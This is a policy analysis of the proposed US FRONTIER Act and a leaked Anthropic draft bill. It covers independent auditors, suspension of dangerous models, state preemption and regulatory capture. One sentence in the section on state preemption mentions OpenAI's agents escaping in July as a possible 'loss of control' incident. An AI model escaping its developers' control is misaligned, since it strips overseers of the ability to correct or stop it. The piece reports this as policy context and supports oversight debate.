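| Who may update safety standards | Commerce | Only Congress |
| Who blocks a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, at Commerce's request |
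| State laws displaced | Rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk | Similar rules, plus state orders suspending a model because of catastrophic risk |

### Company thresholds, federal minimums

The FRONTIER Act keeps California's basic arrangement, in which large developers write their own frameworks. But it would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security a power that no California official has, to set minimum requirements for every framework. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set those requirements and would have to review them at least once a year.

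The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether their safeguards are good enough. The process would work as follows:

1. The IVO reports to Commerce and the developer at least every six months and recommends any corrections.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain what it will do about them.
3. The IVO has another seven days to give its opinion on whether that is enough.
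4. The developer sends Commerce its response and the IVO's opinion within 30 days of receiving the original report.
5. If the IVO ever concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The bill does not expressly require a developer to make the recommended corrections, though Commerce could do so through its rules.

An IVO must judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, based on the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected loss is $10 billion, so the model could pass. If the chance is 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and the same safeguards are inadequate. Two competent IVOs could easily disagree about whether the chance is 1% or 3%, because there are no statistics on an event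 that has never happened. Banks exploited similar uncertainty about rare defaults, but here someone other than the developer would make the estimate.

That safeguard depends on the IVO's independence. To obtain a licence, an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain how it will keep its tests up to date. Commerce must revoke the licence if new technology makes those tests obsolete. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supports the bill, argues that this arrangement uses the industry's specialists while leaving Commerce to set the licensing criteria.

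Anthropic's draft has no licensing standards. Hashim quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, who predicts that auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The ban on tying payment to results would not prevent this, because a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year. The FRONTIER Act also lets developers choose their IVOs, but an IVO that became too lenient could lose its licence.

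Commerce might struggle to use these powers well. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a commentary on the bill, points out that the bill establishes the office responsible for all these rules only in one line of its definitions. The bill gives the office no budget beyond fees to cover the cost of registering developers. The offshore regulator's history suggests that an office without enough experts would tend to adopt whatever the industry proposed.

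### Blocking a dangerous model

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use before going to court. The first order would be provisional and last at most 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, but could skip this if the danger were too urgent.

A developer that wanted a hearing would have to apply within 10 days, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the decision would come on day 40, leaving five days to issue a final order before the provisional one lapsed. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding on the current facts. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

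Before a final order, a court could review the provisional one only on constitutional grounds. It could overturn a final order if the Secretary had acted unlawfully or arbitrarily, but it would not decide for itself whether the model was dangerous. A developer could therefore lose more than a month of business to a mistaken order before any judge examined the evidence.

Anthropic's draft reverses the sequence by requiring Commerce to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluator's findings. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluator, and could block a model for 45 days. It would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

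According to the Cato Institute, the Trump administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models in June without a public explanation, and Anthropic blocked access for all users. The FRONTIER Act would partly address such cases by making its own procedure the only way for the executive branch, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. However, an administration could still use export controls if it gave a different reason.

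Anthropic had also opposed this kind of power before the leak. In July, Newsquawk relayed a report by Punchbowl, a political news outlet, that disagreements with the company had stalled a Senate bill from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their systems' risks publicly, but objected to giving Commerce ongoing power to issue injunctions.

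### What the states would lose

The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause covers three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risk, how outsiders assess it, and how developers report incidents. These are the main subjects of SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Hashim expects both federal texts to displace all three laws. The FRONTIER Act's clause bars states from imposing or enforcing "new substantive obligations". A state might argue that a law already in force is not new, but the bar on enforcement makes that argument uncertain.

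States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers. California's lawsuit against OpenAI would probably survive to the extent it rests on ordinary unfair-competition and nuisance law. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal incident reports and sue under the federal act.

In return, developers would face stricter reporting rules than California's. They would have 72 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and "loss of control" of a model would count even if nobody were hurt. The bill does not define the term, but the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably have qualified. Fines could reach $1 million a day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53, so a developer that withheld a report for 30 days could owe $30 million.

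Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than under existing law. The FRONTIER Act does not mention state suspensions. A state could argue that a direct ban on releasing a dangerous model falls outside the three subjects. However, one of the bill's exceptions suggests that its drafters did not want states to regulate how developers release models.

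The administration has tried to displace state AI laws without Congress. In a December 2025 executive order, it told the Commerce Department to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws it considered too burdensome. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

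### When only Congress can change a threshold

A threshold in a federal statute stays frozen until Congress changes it if no agency may revise it and no state may set a stricter one. Hashim makes this argument against Anthropic's draft, under which Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. The draft would also displace the state laws that might have filled the gap. OSHA can at least revise its frozen chemical limits, whereas Commerce would have no such power over these standards.

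Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, told Hashim that a law displacing many state safety laws should at least create a federal system "that can evolve in time". LawAI had argued earlier, in comments to California's working group on frontier AI, that an AI threshold can cover too much as well as too little, and that legislators tend to leave out a way to update it unless someone pushes for one.

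The FRONTIER Act avoids most of this problem, because Commerce could revise the minimum requirements for frameworks and stop licensing outdated methods. But only Congress could change the harm threshold, and Commerce could raise, but not lower, the computing, revenue and spending thresholds that determine who is covered.

The bill tells Commerce to take account of more efficient algorithms when it sets the thresholds, but does not let it lower the computing threshold. This restriction could matter a great deal. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the example Anthropic uses for its research threshold, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years (10²⁶ ÷ 9). An equally capable model would then fall outside the law, and Commerce could not bring it back in.

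An expiry date is another way to prevent freezing. The June discussion draft limited preemption to three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States would then have regained their powers unless Congress acted. The FRONTIER Act's preemption clause has no expiry date.

An agency with the power to revise a standard can weaken it as easily as strengthen it. A developer that distrusts the current administration therefore has some reason to prefer a threshold that only Congress can change. But states can currently pass stricter laws than SB 53, and Anthropic's draft would have kept California's numbers while preventing states from improving on them.

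### What Anthropic has defended and withdrawn

Anthropic first stood by the draft. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". After criticism from safety advocates, Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, gave a fuller reply. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes it at length.

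Cimino said the draft turned Anthropic's published proposals into legislative language and did not include everything the company wanted. His biggest concession was on preemption, where he called the wording "not precise enough". Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. That revision would remove part of the freezing problem, because a state could then require stricter evaluators even if Commerce could not.

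He defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse. But he thought the standard of proof should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. He compared the procedure to emergency action against workplace dangers. The Secretary of Labor does have to ask a court to stop an imminent danger at work, and can obtain a temporary order without notice. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, while an AI catastrophe might be irreversible, so the government should be able to act first and argue in court afterwards.

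Cimino said Anthropic had taken the numbers in its harm threshold directly from California law, but that it was "probably time to re-evaluate" them. Anthropic's draft makes those numbers much more demanding than SB 53 does, because it uses them to determine when the government may intervene. A developer can plan for a risk years ahead, but Commerce would have to convince a judge that harm on that scale was imminent.

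Anthropic's chief executive went further the next month. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five elements for a federal law:

- Companies must assess the risks of their models.
- Outsiders must test the models and audit the companies.
- Evaluators must work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- A speed limit must prevent AI from improving itself without restraint. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.
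- Government must be able to slow development at the frontier, including by blocking risky training.

The October draft concerned blocking a model's release or use, so a power over training is a significant addition. Amodei also wrote that a federal bill should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling" and leave states free to go further in most areas. He added that complying with the law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agreed with Amodei on both points.

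This is closer to Anthropic's position in June, when it wanted state rules to remain unless Congress passed rules at least as rigorous as the company's own proposals, according to Quartz (2026). But Amodei called his list an early outline, and the words "in most areas" leave room for some preemption. Whether he has withdrawn the preemption clause or only narrowed it will depend on the revised text.

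### Do the companies want rules that hinder rivals?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The phrase means that regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. The administration had already used it in a draft executive order that leaked in 2025, which blamed state AI laws on a "fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. Darren Kimura raised a related concern in August when he warned that OpenAI's proposals for SB 53 could create a "moat".

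The bill's supporters answer that its size cut-offs spare small firms. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and co-sponsor, said it covers "only the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, in a statement in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The cut-offs create three tiers:

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Duties |
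|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | No minimum | No minimum | Reports on new models and safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also a licensed IVO |

Franklin is right about the heaviest duty. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, puts the number of companies in the top tier at roughly five. An established firm that wanted to burden its rivals would be unlikely to choose a rule that applies mainly to itself and its closest competitors.

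His reply is weaker for the middle tier. Revenue of $50 million over three years is about $17 million a year, a thirtieth of California's threshold. A start-up that earned $60 million and spent $1.2 billion on AI over three years would need a framework and a yearly audit if it trained a large enough model, although SB 53 does not require the framework. A company with $1.2 billion to spend can probably afford an auditor, so the rule seems unlikely to force it out of the market. Anthropic's draft sets a computing threshold that is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's, but it would exempt the start-up if developers must also meet the draft's $500 million revenue test.

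The evaluator system's origin also counts against the charge of capture. Fathom, the non-profit that developed the independent verification model, says philanthropists fund it and that it takes no donations from corporations, including AI companies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, however, found that the most demanding state bills had failed, while states had passed modest ones that mirror industry practice and so tend to favour established companies.

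Sacks suspects the companies of wanting rules that are too heavy for their rivals, whereas safety advocates accused Anthropic of wanting rules that are too light for itself. Anthropic's leaked draft fits the second suspicion better, because self-certified evaluators, a difficult path to a court order and protection from stricter state laws would help smaller developers as well as large ones. Amodei's waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest, because it would first delay whichever company had the strongest model. It could still protect the leaders if rivals had to wait just as long and could not use the time to catch up.

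### Where the proposals stand

The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on the day Obernolte introduced it, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September 9. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

Anthropic's draft is still a proposal, which the company has promised to revise, and Amodei's principles are not yet legislative text. SB 53 therefore remains in force, and the New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect on January 1, two days before the FRONTIER Act would lapse.
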